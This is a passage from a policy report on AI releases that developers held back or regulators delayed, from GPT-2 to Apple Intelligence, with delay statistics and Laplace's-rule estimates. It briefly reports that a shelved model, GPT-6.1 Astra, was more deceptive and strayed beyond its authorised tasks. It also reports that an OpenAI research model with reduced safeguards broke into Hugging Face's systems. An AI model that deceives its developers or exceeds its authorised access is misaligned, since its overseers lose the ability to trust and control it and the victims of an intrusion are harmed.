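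Two master's students at Brown University did publish their copy of GPT-2 that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and noted that the students had never worked on language models before. The students reused much of the code of Grover, a similar model built to write and detect fake news, and their copy scored close to GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. They argued that so many people could replicate GPT-2 that publishing a copy was reasonable, especially as such models help to detect machine-written text. Their reconstruction of the training data stayed in use longer than the model, and people were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

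Anyone could therefore download a model much like the full GPT-2 more than two months before OpenAI released it. Other developers had also published larger language models by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release, which by then was probably more useful than any protection the delay provided.

### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, so perhaps people should stop making babies. Matt Gardner, who worked on language models, complained that OpenAI had given journalists early access under an embargo, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. The Next Web quotes both. The digital rights group EFF argued that OpenAI could have handled the release much better,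 whether or not it was right to withhold the model.

*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that some critics suspected a publicity stunt to advertise an unreleased product. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that the company wanted a discussion about how to assess such risks and who should do it. Its representatives also said they had never known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be sure it was safe. They were mainly concerned about text generators in general. Headlines about an AI too dangerous to release went well beyond what OpenAI had said.

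The press embargo gives the charge some basis, and OpenAI gained a lot of attention whatever its motives. But a company that only wanted headlines would be unlikely to spend months negotiating with universities and then publish evidence that its fears had not come true. Gardner's complaint is more serious, because in February independent researchers could not test OpenAI's claims about the large model.

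In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI partly sided with critics of its approach to GPT-2, calling it "outsized caution" and linking it to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. He said that nobody had based the decision on a sudden leap, and that releasing GPT-2 step by step was exactly what OpenAI now recommended. He feared that the company was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would delay a model. The 2019 announcement supports Brundage's account of the decision, since it lists ordinary dangers such as spam and fake news.

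Clark looked back at the decision in 2024, after moving to Anthropic. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compares such warnings to bets on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison notes that training a GPT-2-class model cost about $20 by then.

### Imagen, Voicebox and Voice Engine

From 2022, developers applied similar caution to models that generate images and voices.

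| Model | What the developer withheld | Main reason | Later release | Comparable models from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (Google, May 2022) | The model, its code and any public demo | Misuse and biased training data | To cloud customers in 2023 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 |
| Voicebox (Meta, June 2023) | The model and its code | Misuse | None known | ElevenLabs' hosted service, from January 2023 |
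| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | Voice cloning, except for a few partners | Impersonation, especially in an election year | Still a limited preview a year later | ElevenLabs' hosted service, from January 2023 |

Google withheld Imagen, which turns written descriptions into pictures, as much because of the model's flaws as because of how people might use it. Google Research's *Imagen* explains that part of the training data came from a collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs. In early tests, Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to gender stereotypes. Google also wanted to find a way to let outsiders examine the model without giving everyone unrestricted access.

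Three months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, whose weights soon leaked. Google moved much more slowly. In November 2022 it announced two demos that would let people generate only imaginary cities and cartoon monsters, according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022). Neowin reported that Imagen became generally available to Google Cloud customers in mid-2023. Google later offered Imagen's successor to the public through Bard. It kept the weights on its own servers.

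Meta's Voicebox model could imitate a voice from a two-second recording. Meta published a paper and audio samples but withheld the model, citing the risk of misuse. This was unusual for Meta, which released the weights of Llama 2 a month later. Other developers soon released similar models, and by the end of 2023 the start-up Coqui had published the weights of one that could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech.

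OpenAI's Voice Engine could copy a voice from a 15-second recording. The company already used it for the preset voices in ChatGPT and withheld only the ability to copy new ones. This could keep OpenAI's own product out of a scandal, but it could not prevent the misuse OpenAI feared, because ElevenLabs had been selling the same ability for more than a year. In January 2024, two months before OpenAI announced Voice Engine, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs' software.

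### Who decides when the delay ends

When Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT, it published the conditions for restoring the service and the deadlines for meeting them. OpenAI set its own conditions for releasing GPT-2 and judged whether it had met them. It could have changed them at any time, and no outside body could check or enforce them.

The partners could test the unreleased versions, but under the agreement they had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. They also needed OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggests that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering result.

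A developer's decision to hold back a model for safety can also restrict access more completely than a national order, because it usually applies in every country. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a VPN during the four-week block, but nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could use the full GPT-2 until someone released it or built a copy.

A company that voluntarily delays a model can end the delay when a rival releases something similar. OpenAI said it published the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May 2019 partly because other developers could train comparable models. In April 2025 its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, explicitly allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is reasonable for a single company, since a delay achieves less once people can get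 the same thing elsewhere. But if every developer follows this policy, the least cautious one can determine how soon the others release their models. A government authority can hold all the companies in its territory to the same rule.

### Self-delays in 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

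OpenAI had worried about how people would use GPT-2, which worked as intended. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behaviour, so a rival's release would not have made it any safer to launch. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, but it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new model. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of the tests, as it did in 2019.

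Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos models was closer to the GPT-2 case. The company wanted selected partners to fix software vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar tool. It had been limiting access for about two months when the Commerce Department imposed its own restrictions in June 2026.

### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model protects people only if it delays attackers more than defenders. Commey analyzes this mathematically, assuming that each group looks for a substitute, such as stolen weights, a model of its own or a foreign model. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt).

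Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as small companies and volunteer programmers. After a year, the attackers would have a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute, and the defenders a 50 percent chance. Withholding a model would then delay defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop. But it delays unskilled attackers most, because they have few other ways to get such a model. Withholding can still be the best policy if unskilled attackers would do enough damage.

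Withholding GPT-2 probably hindered casual spammers more than state agencies. A state agency could have found the $50,000 and two competent programmers needed to replicate the model, while a casual spammer probably would not have bothered. Solaiman and colleagues similarly concluded in 2019 that the staged release would mainly affect attackers with low or moderate skills.

Commey also analyses a head start for selected defenders, which resembles Anthropic's approach to Mythos, although Commey's version ends with the developer publishing the weights. The head start works only if the defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With defenders working at a rate of μ and a head start of τ years, the probability is

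μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline rates assume that defenders need about five months on average, and a one-year head start then succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and a longer head start hardly helps. The number of repaired systems is therefore better evidence of success than the length of the delay.

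These rates are assumptions, and the best policy depends heavily on them. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18 percent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, a head start followed by open release in 31 percent, and immediate open release with safeguards in 44 percent. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for developer control rose to 32 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right.

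Some of the available measurements suggest that withholding a model now delays the spread of similar capabilities for less time than before. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weights models performed about as well in hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But attackers cannot necessarily use an open model as soon as it appears. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its Kimi K3 model, which puts it out of reach for most individuals and small organisations.

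Restrictions can also hinder defenders during an attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked their requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weights model running on their own computers.

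OpenAI investigated the intrusion and traced it mainly to one of its own research models, which it had been testing internally with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had not released the model to anyone.

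## Launches withheld from Europe without a regulator's request

In 2024 several companies launched AI products in the United States but kept them out of the EU for weeks or months, whereas developers who withhold a model for safety usually withhold it everywhere. Most of the companies cited European law, although no authority is known to have asked them to wait. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, and Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the products below.

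| Product | United States | Britain | EU | Reason the company gave | Known changes by the EU launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | 4 March 2024 | 4 March 2024 | 14 May 2024 | None | An Irish company responsible for users' data, and new terms |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | 24 September 2024 | By 3 October 2024 | 22 October 2024 | "External reviews" | None announced |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 28 October 2024 in American English, 11 December in British English | 31 March 2025 | Digital Markets Act | More languages |
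| Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 28 February 2025 | Regulation | None announced |

If the law was the real reason, these were cases of legal self-withholding. Critics suspect that some companies had commercial or political reasons.

### Apple Intelligence and the Digital Markets Act

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features that rewrite text, summarise notifications and edit photos on Apple's devices. Apple presented it in June 2024 and announced on 21 June that EU users would probably not get it that year. In a statement printed in TechRadar's *Apple won't bring Apple Intelligence to EU 'over regulatory uncertainties'* (2024), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), saying the law's interoperability requirements could force the company to put users' privacy and security at risk.

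The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies free access to the same features that its own services use. For example, if Apple's assistant can read a user's messages to answer a question, a rival assistant may be entitled to the same access. Apple may protect the integrity of its system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. The duty covers only features that Apple offers in the EU, so Apple can avoid it by withholding a feature. AppleInsider's *EU hits back at Apple withholding Apple Intelligence from the region* points out that nothing in the Act obliges Apple to sell Europeans the same features as Americans.

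Apple released the first features on 28 October 2024, in American English only (Apple, 2024). People in Britain and most other countries could use them at once by switching their device to that language. In the EU, this worked on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads. The EU had designated Apple as a gatekeeper for the iPhone and iPad operating systems, but not for the Mac's. Apple withheld the features only on the devices the DMA covered, which is good evidence that the law influenced its decision.

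Language support may also have affected the timing. Apple released Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU on 31 March 2025, the day it added French, German, Italian and Spanish (Apple, 2025). The Pixel Envy post *Apple Intelligence Is Coming to the E.U. In April* argues that many Europeans faced no real delay, since the features were not available in their first language any earlier.

But this doesn't explain what happened in Ireland. Apple added Irish English to Apple Intelligence on 11 December 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Officially Launching Today in the UK, Canada* (2024). Mac users in Ireland could use it that day, while iPhone users had to wait another 110 days.

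EU iPhones eventually got the same features as American ones, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple Intelligence hits EU iPhones and Vision Pro*. In its announcement, Apple did not mention any change to comply with the DMA or any agreement with the European Commission, which enforces it. Apple had announced the April launch in October, only four months after it called the law too uncertain. Apple may have settled its concerns privately, or the legal risk may have been smaller than it suggested in June.

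### The dispute over Siri AI

In 2026 Apple withheld another product because of the same law. On 8 June it announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that its next iPhone and iPad software, due later that year, would launch in the EU without the new version of Siri, and that it had no timeline for adding it. Macs and Apple's headset would get the new version.

Apple said regulators wanted it to give rival assistants direct access to users' private data, and control over other apps, as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rivals use the same features more safely. It proposed to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

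Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because the DMA does not prohibit new products. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, also quotes him as saying that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption. He argued that other assistants would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during that time.

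These accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The Commission did not forbid Siri AI, but it required Apple to open the features to rivals at launch rather than later. Apple could have accepted that condition but chose not to. The case is still legal self-withholding, but it is closer to a regulator's request than the 2024 case because officials had considered and rejected specific plans.

Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the matter by video on 30 June (Stanciuc 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In early October, EU iPhones still did not have Siri AI. The Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman expected a delay of about five months at best and saw it as an attempt to pressure the Commission (van Genabith 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*).

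### OpenAI's voice mode and Sora

On 24 September 2024, OpenAI began offering Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people hold a spoken conversation with ChatGPT, to all Plus and Team subscribers outside the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollout was complete except in places that "require additional external review" (Windows Central (2024)).

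TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Advanced Voice mode is unavailable in the EU* (2024) reported that by 3 October British subscribers had Advanced Voice Mode, and business and education customers in the EU were starting to get it. Plus subscribers in the EU got it on 22 October, four weeks after the American launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024).

A privacy review seems the most likely reason for the exclusions, since all the excluded countries have data protection laws similar to the GDPR. Some reporters suspected that the cause was the AI Act, which bans certain systems that recognise emotions, but OpenAI denied this. The ban did not apply until February 2025 and, according to Taylor Wessing, covers emotion recognition only in workplaces and education. The AI Act also doesn't apply in Britain or Switzerland, which OpenAI had excluded too. OpenAI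 did not say who was carrying out the reviews. If a data protection authority had asked it to wait, the case would resemble Bard's, but there is no public evidence of such a request.

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, took longer to reach Europe. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), published on 9 December, offered it to paying subscribers everywhere ChatGPT was available except Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. According to AFP's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025), Altman wrote that day that the delay was to "comply with regulation" and that OpenAI might have future products it could not offer in Europe at all.

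He did not say which regulation, and press accounts disagreed. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI releases Sora, its text-to-video generator* (2024) cited copyright issues, ActuIA cited the GDPR and the DMA, and The Decoder's *OpenAI brings Sora video generator to UK and EU* cited the EU's AI rules. The DMA and the AI Act are EU laws, so they do not explain why Britain also had to wait.

Sora reached Britain and the EU on the same day, 81 days after the American launch. OpenAI announced no special version for Europe, and its limits on uploading pictures of people had applied in every country from the start. Computing costs may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI wrote in December that it was still working to make the technology affordable, and leaving out Europe reduced demand.

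### Caution or pressure

Companies say unclear rules make it sensible to wait. According to CEPA, an American policy institute, more than 50 companies, including European firms such as Ericsson and Spotify, signed an open letter drafted by Meta in September 2024 that asked for more regulatory certainty. GovAI, in a study of 375 releases, also tentatively attributes most European delays to regulation.

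The best evidence for this view is regulators' earlier actions. Italy's order had made ChatGPT unavailable there within four months of its launch, and Google had postponed Bard after questions from Ireland. Apple also had a specific reason for caution. Around the time of its June 2024 announcement, the Commission told it that its existing products appeared to breach the DMA. An analyst quoted in iMore's *EU says Apple withholding Apple Intelligence from the EU market is anti-competitive* thought it "not plausible" that Apple was trying to strong-arm the EU. Withholding a product from a market of 448 million people is also expensive.

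Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, suspected a commercial motive and called Apple's decision a "stunning, open declaration" that it was disabling competition where it already had a stronghold. She was giving a short answer at a conference and offered no evidence about Apple's reasoning. According to CEPA, many European policymakers believed that companies were slowing launches to make a political point. Bill Echikson, a senior fellow at CEPA's Digital Innovation Initiative, considered that possible but put more weight on uncertainty about fines (Burke (2025), in *Innovation Gap*).

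The critics' best evidence is that some products arrived late but apparently unchanged. Meta's assistant supports their case even more strongly, because it launched in the EU without the training data that Meta had called necessary. Public complaints about a delay can also help a company campaign against a law, even when the legal concern is real.

Consumer and privacy groups mostly argue instead that the law may well cause a delay, but the company is responsible because it should have designed its product to comply. This argument does not depend on the company having a hidden motive. Jackson (2025), in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, quotes Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who said that people are "not missing out" if a company cannot guarantee that its product respects the law. Vera Jourová, the EU commissioner who had led work on the GDPR, also accepted that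 Europeans might get some products up to half a year late.

Apple's caution and commercial interest are hard to separate. The DMA would require the company to share valuable features with its competitors, so a delay both reduces its legal risk and protects its business. Proof of a commercial motive would therefore not show that the legal concern was false.

### Tests for the cause of a delay

Since companies rarely publish their internal reasons, outsiders have to compare the circumstances.

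| Test | What the answer suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did Britain get the product earlier? | If so, the wording of the GDPR was not the obstacle, though an EU-only law or the way EU authorities work may have been. If not, EU-only laws are unlikely to be the whole reason. | A company may treat all of Europe as one market for convenience. |
| Were rivals' products available in the EU? | If so, the law did not forbid that kind of product. | Rivals may accept more legal risk, and the DMA binds only gatekeepers. |
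| Did the product or its terms change before launch? | Changes to how the company handles data suggest that it needed time to comply. | A company may do legal work that outsiders cannot see. |
| Can language or computing capacity explain the gap? | They are weak explanations if the model already worked in European languages and served some EU customers. | An app for the public may need far more capacity than a programming interface. |

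Comparing launches in Britain and the EU works best for delays blamed on data protection, because British and EU law on it are nearly identical. The comparison is less useful for Apple Intelligence, because Britain was never subject to the EU's Digital Markets Act. Comparing iPhones with Macs is more informative in that case.

### The tests applied to Claude

Anthropic launched its chatbot Claude 2 in July 2023 and later extended it to 95 countries, none of them in the EU. It gave no reason for leaving out the EU. The Decoder's *ChatGPT competitor Claude 2 launches in more countries* suggested languages, privacy or a shortage of computing power as possible reasons. In early 2024 Anthropic opened its API to European developers.

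Anthropic released its next models, the Claude 3 family, on 4 March. EU developers could use the largest, Opus, through the API immediately, but the public had to wait 71 days for the web app. For part of that time, Opus was the highest-ranked model in the world on the index GovAI used. Anthropic's *Claude is now available in Europe* (2024) announced the web app, an iPhone app and a plan for business teams, again without explaining the wait.

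British users had no delay under a nearly identical version of the GDPR, so its wording can't have made an EU launch impossible. The AI Act was not yet in force, and Anthropic was not a gatekeeper under the DMA. Concern about enforcement is a more likely reason for the delay. Britain has one data protection authority, whereas a company without a recognised EU base could face action from the authority in each member state, as OpenAI had in Italy a year earlier.

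The evidence from rivals is mixed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Brings Claude Chatbot to Europe* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and products from the French company Mistral were already available in the EU, but Google's Gemini app was not. EU law clearly allowed chatbots in general, but ChatGPT was facing privacy complaints there, which gave a newcomer a reason to prepare carefully.

The Decoder reports that by the time Anthropic launched, it had updated its terms and privacy policy, changed how long it kept data, and made its Irish subsidiary the data controller for users in the EEA, Britain and Switzerland. A data controller decides how and why to use personal data, and carries the main responsibility for it under the GDPR. The API may have come first because a business that builds a product on it is normally the controller for its own customers' data, while Anthropic is the controller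 for people who use its app.

Language support explains little of the delay, because the models Anthropic released to the EU public in May were the ones developers there had been using since March. A shortage of computing capacity is harder to rule out. Anthropic could serve some European customers, but a free app for the whole EU would have attracted many more.

Canadians also had to wait for Anthropic's app and API, which launched there together in May 2024 or later. The launch announcement included the Team plan, which Anthropic introduced that month. The GDPR cannot explain the Canadian delay, though Canada's own privacy law might. Anthropic may also have had too few staff to prepare for many countries at once.

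Preparation for European data protection rules was probably the main cause of Claude's delay, perhaps together with limited staff or computing power. There is almost no evidence that Anthropic wanted to pressure lawmakers. According to Heise's *Claude now also available in Europe*, the claim that data protection rules caused the delay came from media reports. If Anthropic had wanted to use the delay against those rules, it would have had good reason to make that claim itself.

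## How the cases compare and how often blocks occurred

In at least eight cases before 2025, Western authorities delayed, restricted or ended the release or training of AI software.

| Case | Authority and instrument | Order or request | Timing | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geospatial software, 2020 | US Commerce Department, export rule | Formal order | Before export | Unlicensed exports of a narrow class of image-analysis tools | Three years | The control lapsed |
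| Clearview AI in Canada, 2020–21 | Federal and provincial privacy authorities, joint investigation | Formal orders after the company had withdrawn | After launch | Face recognition service for Canadian clients | No known end | Nothing |
| Everalbum, 2021 | US Federal Trade Commission, settlement | Formal order | After launch | Face recognition models | Permanently | Nothing |
| Replika, 2023 | Italy's Garante, GDPR | Formal order | After launch | The app in Italy | More than five months | The Garante suspended its order on six conditions |
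| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy's Garante, GDPR | Formal order | After launch | The chatbot in Italy | About four weeks | New notices, opt-outs and age checks |
| Bard, 2023 | Ireland's DPC, urgent questions | Request | Before EU launch | The EU launch | Up to four weeks | New notices and user controls |
| Meta's AI training, 2024 | Irish and British data protection authorities | Request | Before training | Training on Europeans' public posts | Under five months in Britain, over 11 in the EU | A revised plan |
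| Grok, 2024 | Ireland's DPC, court application | Request, then a binding promise to the court | After training began | Use of one set of posts | Permanently | Nothing; X deleted the data |

Developers held back at least ten more products by their own decision.

| Case | Type of decision | What the developer held back | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Safety | The full weights | 264 days | OpenAI's own judgement |
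| Imagen, 2022 | Safety | The model and its code | About a year | Release to cloud customers |
| Voicebox, 2023 | Safety | The model and its code | No known end | Nothing |
| Voice Engine, 2024 | Safety | Voice cloning for the public | More than a year | No known general release |
| Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | Probably legal | The web app in the EU | 71 days | Launch with new terms |
| Meta AI, 2024 | Legal | The assistant in the EU | Nine months | Launch of a limited version |
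| Multimodal Llama, 2024 | Legal | The licence for EU developers | Almost two years | A different model with an unrestricted licence |
| Advanced Voice Mode, 2024 | Probably legal | The feature for EU subscribers | Four weeks | Launch without announced changes |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Legal | iPhone features in the EU | Five months | Launch with more languages |
| Sora, 2024 | Legal | The service in Britain and the EU | 81 days | Launch without announced changes |

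No known formal order stopped a general-purpose model before its first release. The Garante acted against Replika and ChatGPT when people were already using them, and the DPC delayed Bard's EU launch by asking questions.

The regulators in Italy and Ireland led all five interventions over chatbots and language models, and Britain's regulator joined them only in the request to Meta. Every other EU country had an authority with the same powers. If Italy's regulator had been as cautious as its neighbours, no Western order would have taken a chatbot offline before 2025. The number of blocks therefore depended as much on the choices of a few officials as on the law.

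The European blocks mostly ended with better notices, objection forms, age checks or risk assessments. None made a developer withdraw or retrain a model. Only the American settlement with Everalbum required a company to destroy models, which were used for facial recognition.

### Grounds, reach, enforcement and exit

Authorities and developers rarely worried about the same products. The European regulators acted on privacy and the protection of children, while developers withheld models mainly because they feared fraud, impersonation and disinformation. No authority intervened against GPT-2 or Voice Engine, and OpenAI and Google considered ChatGPT and Bard ready for the public. Companies that withheld products for legal reasons cited the same grounds as the regulators, but decided for themselves how much risk to accept.

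A government block applies only in the authority's own territory, but that can include many people. Meta had more than 400 million users in Europe when it was preparing to train on their posts, according to Tech Monitor. A developer acting on safety grounds usually withholds a model everywhere, and such restrictions spread after 2019. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also released their text generator, Grover, in steps, according to Solaiman and colleagues. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that by 2023 developers closed or limited access to language models more often than they had before GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed fairly open, while large companies tended to keep their more powerful ones closed.

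Developers therefore kept far more model weights from the public than governments did. But keeping weights private also protects a company's business, so caution was not always the reason.

An order carries penalties, but it works only if the company has something to lose in the country and still controls the product. Clearview had little to lose in Europe. The think tank CEPS (2026) uses DeepSeek to show why control matters. The EU's AI Act requires some foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, but a representative can do nothing about copies of the weights that people pass on. By contrast, a developer's own decision carries no penalties, and nobody can make the developer keep to it.

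The Garante published conditions for ending its orders, while developers decided for themselves when to end safety delays. Legal self-withholding usually ended when the company decided that the European market was worth the regulatory burden. Lagercrantz, a researcher at the policy institute CEPA, expected most companies to accept EU regulation because they would find the market too lucrative to ignore. Five of the six legal cases in the table fit that expectation, since the products arrived within nine months. The exception is Llama, which Meta gives away, so losing European developers probably cost the company little revenue.

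### GovAI's count of delayed releases

GovAI compiled the broadest count of late launches, covering 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases (about 41) in the EU and 7 percent (about 26) in Britain. The sum is close to the 68 instances whose causes GovAI examined, so GovAI must have counted a model twice if it arrived late in both markets.

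Meta had the highest rates, about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in Britain. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the capability index GovAI used, and EU users had to wait once, for the Claude 3 Opus web app.

GovAI searched public sources for the most likely cause of each of the 68 instances. It judged regulation to be the main cause of 56, though not necessarily the only one. In nine others, the main cause appeared to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three are in neither group.

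Data protection law appeared to be the main legal barrier, especially when developers wanted to train on personal data. Models for images, audio and live video had more difficulty than text models. GovAI attributes the higher EU rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The researchers warned that enforcement could still create barriers (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

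GovAI's percentages cover all eight years. The rate was probably higher before 2025, because GovAI found that delays became less common over time, with none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that delays declined because companies that had started as research organisations built up legal departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators clarified what data protection law required.

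### What public statements can show

The 2024 launches show why GovAI's attributions can only be tentative. Taylor Wessing (2024) linked the delay of OpenAI's voice mode to the AI Act, though OpenAI denied the connection. Apple did not reply to questions from Euronews (2024) about its plans for Europe before publication, and Meta said it had no spokesperson available. Companies also have an interest in blaming the law, because a regulatory delay looks better than one caused by a chip shortage.

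Press reports can also get the extent of a delay wrong. Euronews wrote that Meta's upgraded Llama would not come to Europe, but Meta withheld only the versions that take images. Anyone relying on that article would have recorded the whole release as withheld. One decision can also produce many instances. Meta's exclusion clause covered several models, which may help explain the company's high rate.

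GovAI's figures also depend on its choice of four companies, which does not include Apple, X or Luka, the developer of Replika. Fortune (2025) also listed Microsoft's Copilot among the products that European law had delayed. GovAI compared release dates with those in the United States, so its figures would probably leave out Italy's order against ChatGPT, which suspended a product that had launched on time.

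The percentages also count a delay of a few weeks the same as a model that was never released, and the length of a delay depends on which start and end dates are used. Meta's assistant reached the EU nine months after Meta paused its training there but, by Jackson's count, 18 months after the American launch. Google's AI Overviews, which put AI-written summaries above search results, reached the EU nine months after their American launch, but only eight EU countries had them in April 2025, so a researcher has to decide whether that counts as an EU release.

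Some news coverage overstated GovAI's findings. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* attributes the whole 11 percent to data protection rules and describes the releases as "delayed or blocked". GovAI did not attribute every delay to regulation, and companies themselves made most of the decisions it counted.

### How the definition changes the rate

A company could delay each of the 375 releases in two markets, which makes 750 combinations of release and market. GovAI attributed 56 delays mainly to regulation, a rate of about 7.5 percent. This is how often companies probably released a model late, or not at all, because of regulation, rather than how often a government stopped them. Up to May 2026, Bard was the only launch by these four companies that a European authority had publicly held up. Counting only known interventions, the rate is 1 in 750,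 or about 0.13 percent.

If the definition also requires a formal order before the first release, the count falls to zero. But a rate of zero would imply that such an order can never happen, which 375 releases cannot prove. A common correction for this problem is the rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened k times on n occasions, the rule estimates its probability on the next occasion as

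(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule assumes that the event has the same unknown probability on every occasion, and that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the evidence. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary occasions to the record, one on which the event happened and one on which it did not. For no formal orders in 375 releases, the rule gives a probability of 1/377.

The next table applies the rule to different definitions. The yearly counts cover 2019 to 2024, and a year with more than one block counts once.

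| What counts as an event | Occasions | Events | Observed rate | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal order stopping a general-purpose model's first release | 375 releases, 2018–2026 | 0 | 0% | 1/377, or 0.3% |
| The same | About 30 large models by April 2025 | 0 | 0% | 1/32, or 3% |
| The same | 6 years | 0 | 0% | 1/8, or 12.5% |
| Formal order that took a chatbot offline | 6 years | 1 (2023) | 17% | 2/8, or 25% |
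| Such an order, or a request that delayed a chatbot's launch | 6 years | 1 (2023) | 17% | 2/8, or 25% |
| Any of these, or a block on training a language model | 6 years | 2 (2023, 2024) | 33% | 3/8, or 37.5% |
| Any new block on AI software of any kind | 6 years | 4 (2020, 2021, 2023, 2024) | 67% | 5/8, or 62.5% |
| Delay caused mainly by regulation | 750 releases and markets | 56 | 7.5% | 57/752, or 7.6% |

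The estimates range from 0.3 percent to more than 60 percent. Counting requests as well as orders against chatbots adds no years, because Google postponed Bard in the same year that Italy issued its two orders. Counting blocks on training adds 2024, when Meta and X stopped using Europeans' posts for training. If the broadest definition covered the European orders that Clearview largely ignored, it would also include 2022, and the estimate would rise to 6/8.

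Part of this range arises because some estimates are per model and others are per year. The four companies published about 47 models a year on average. If each model had a 1 in 377 chance of being subject to a formal order, the chance of at least one order in a year would be about 12 percent, almost the same as the yearly estimate of 1/8. Someone who quotes 0.3 percent per model and someone who quotes 12.5 percent per year may therefore agree about the risk.

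The figure of about 30 large models comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and covers publicly available models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Kumar and Manning expect about 165 such models by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. If each of the roughly 135 new models had a 1 in 32 chance of facing a formal order before release, there would be about four such orders. At 1 in 377, there would probably be none. Both estimates start from zero orders, and the first is higher only because 30 models without an order are weaker evidence of low risk than 375.

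Kumar and Manning also expect the number of large models to grow faster each year. If each release keeps the same chance of being blocked, blocks should become more frequent, but if the chance of a block in any given year stays constant, a shrinking share of models will be blocked. The record up to 2024 is too short to show which assumption is better.

### Why Laplace's rule is weak here

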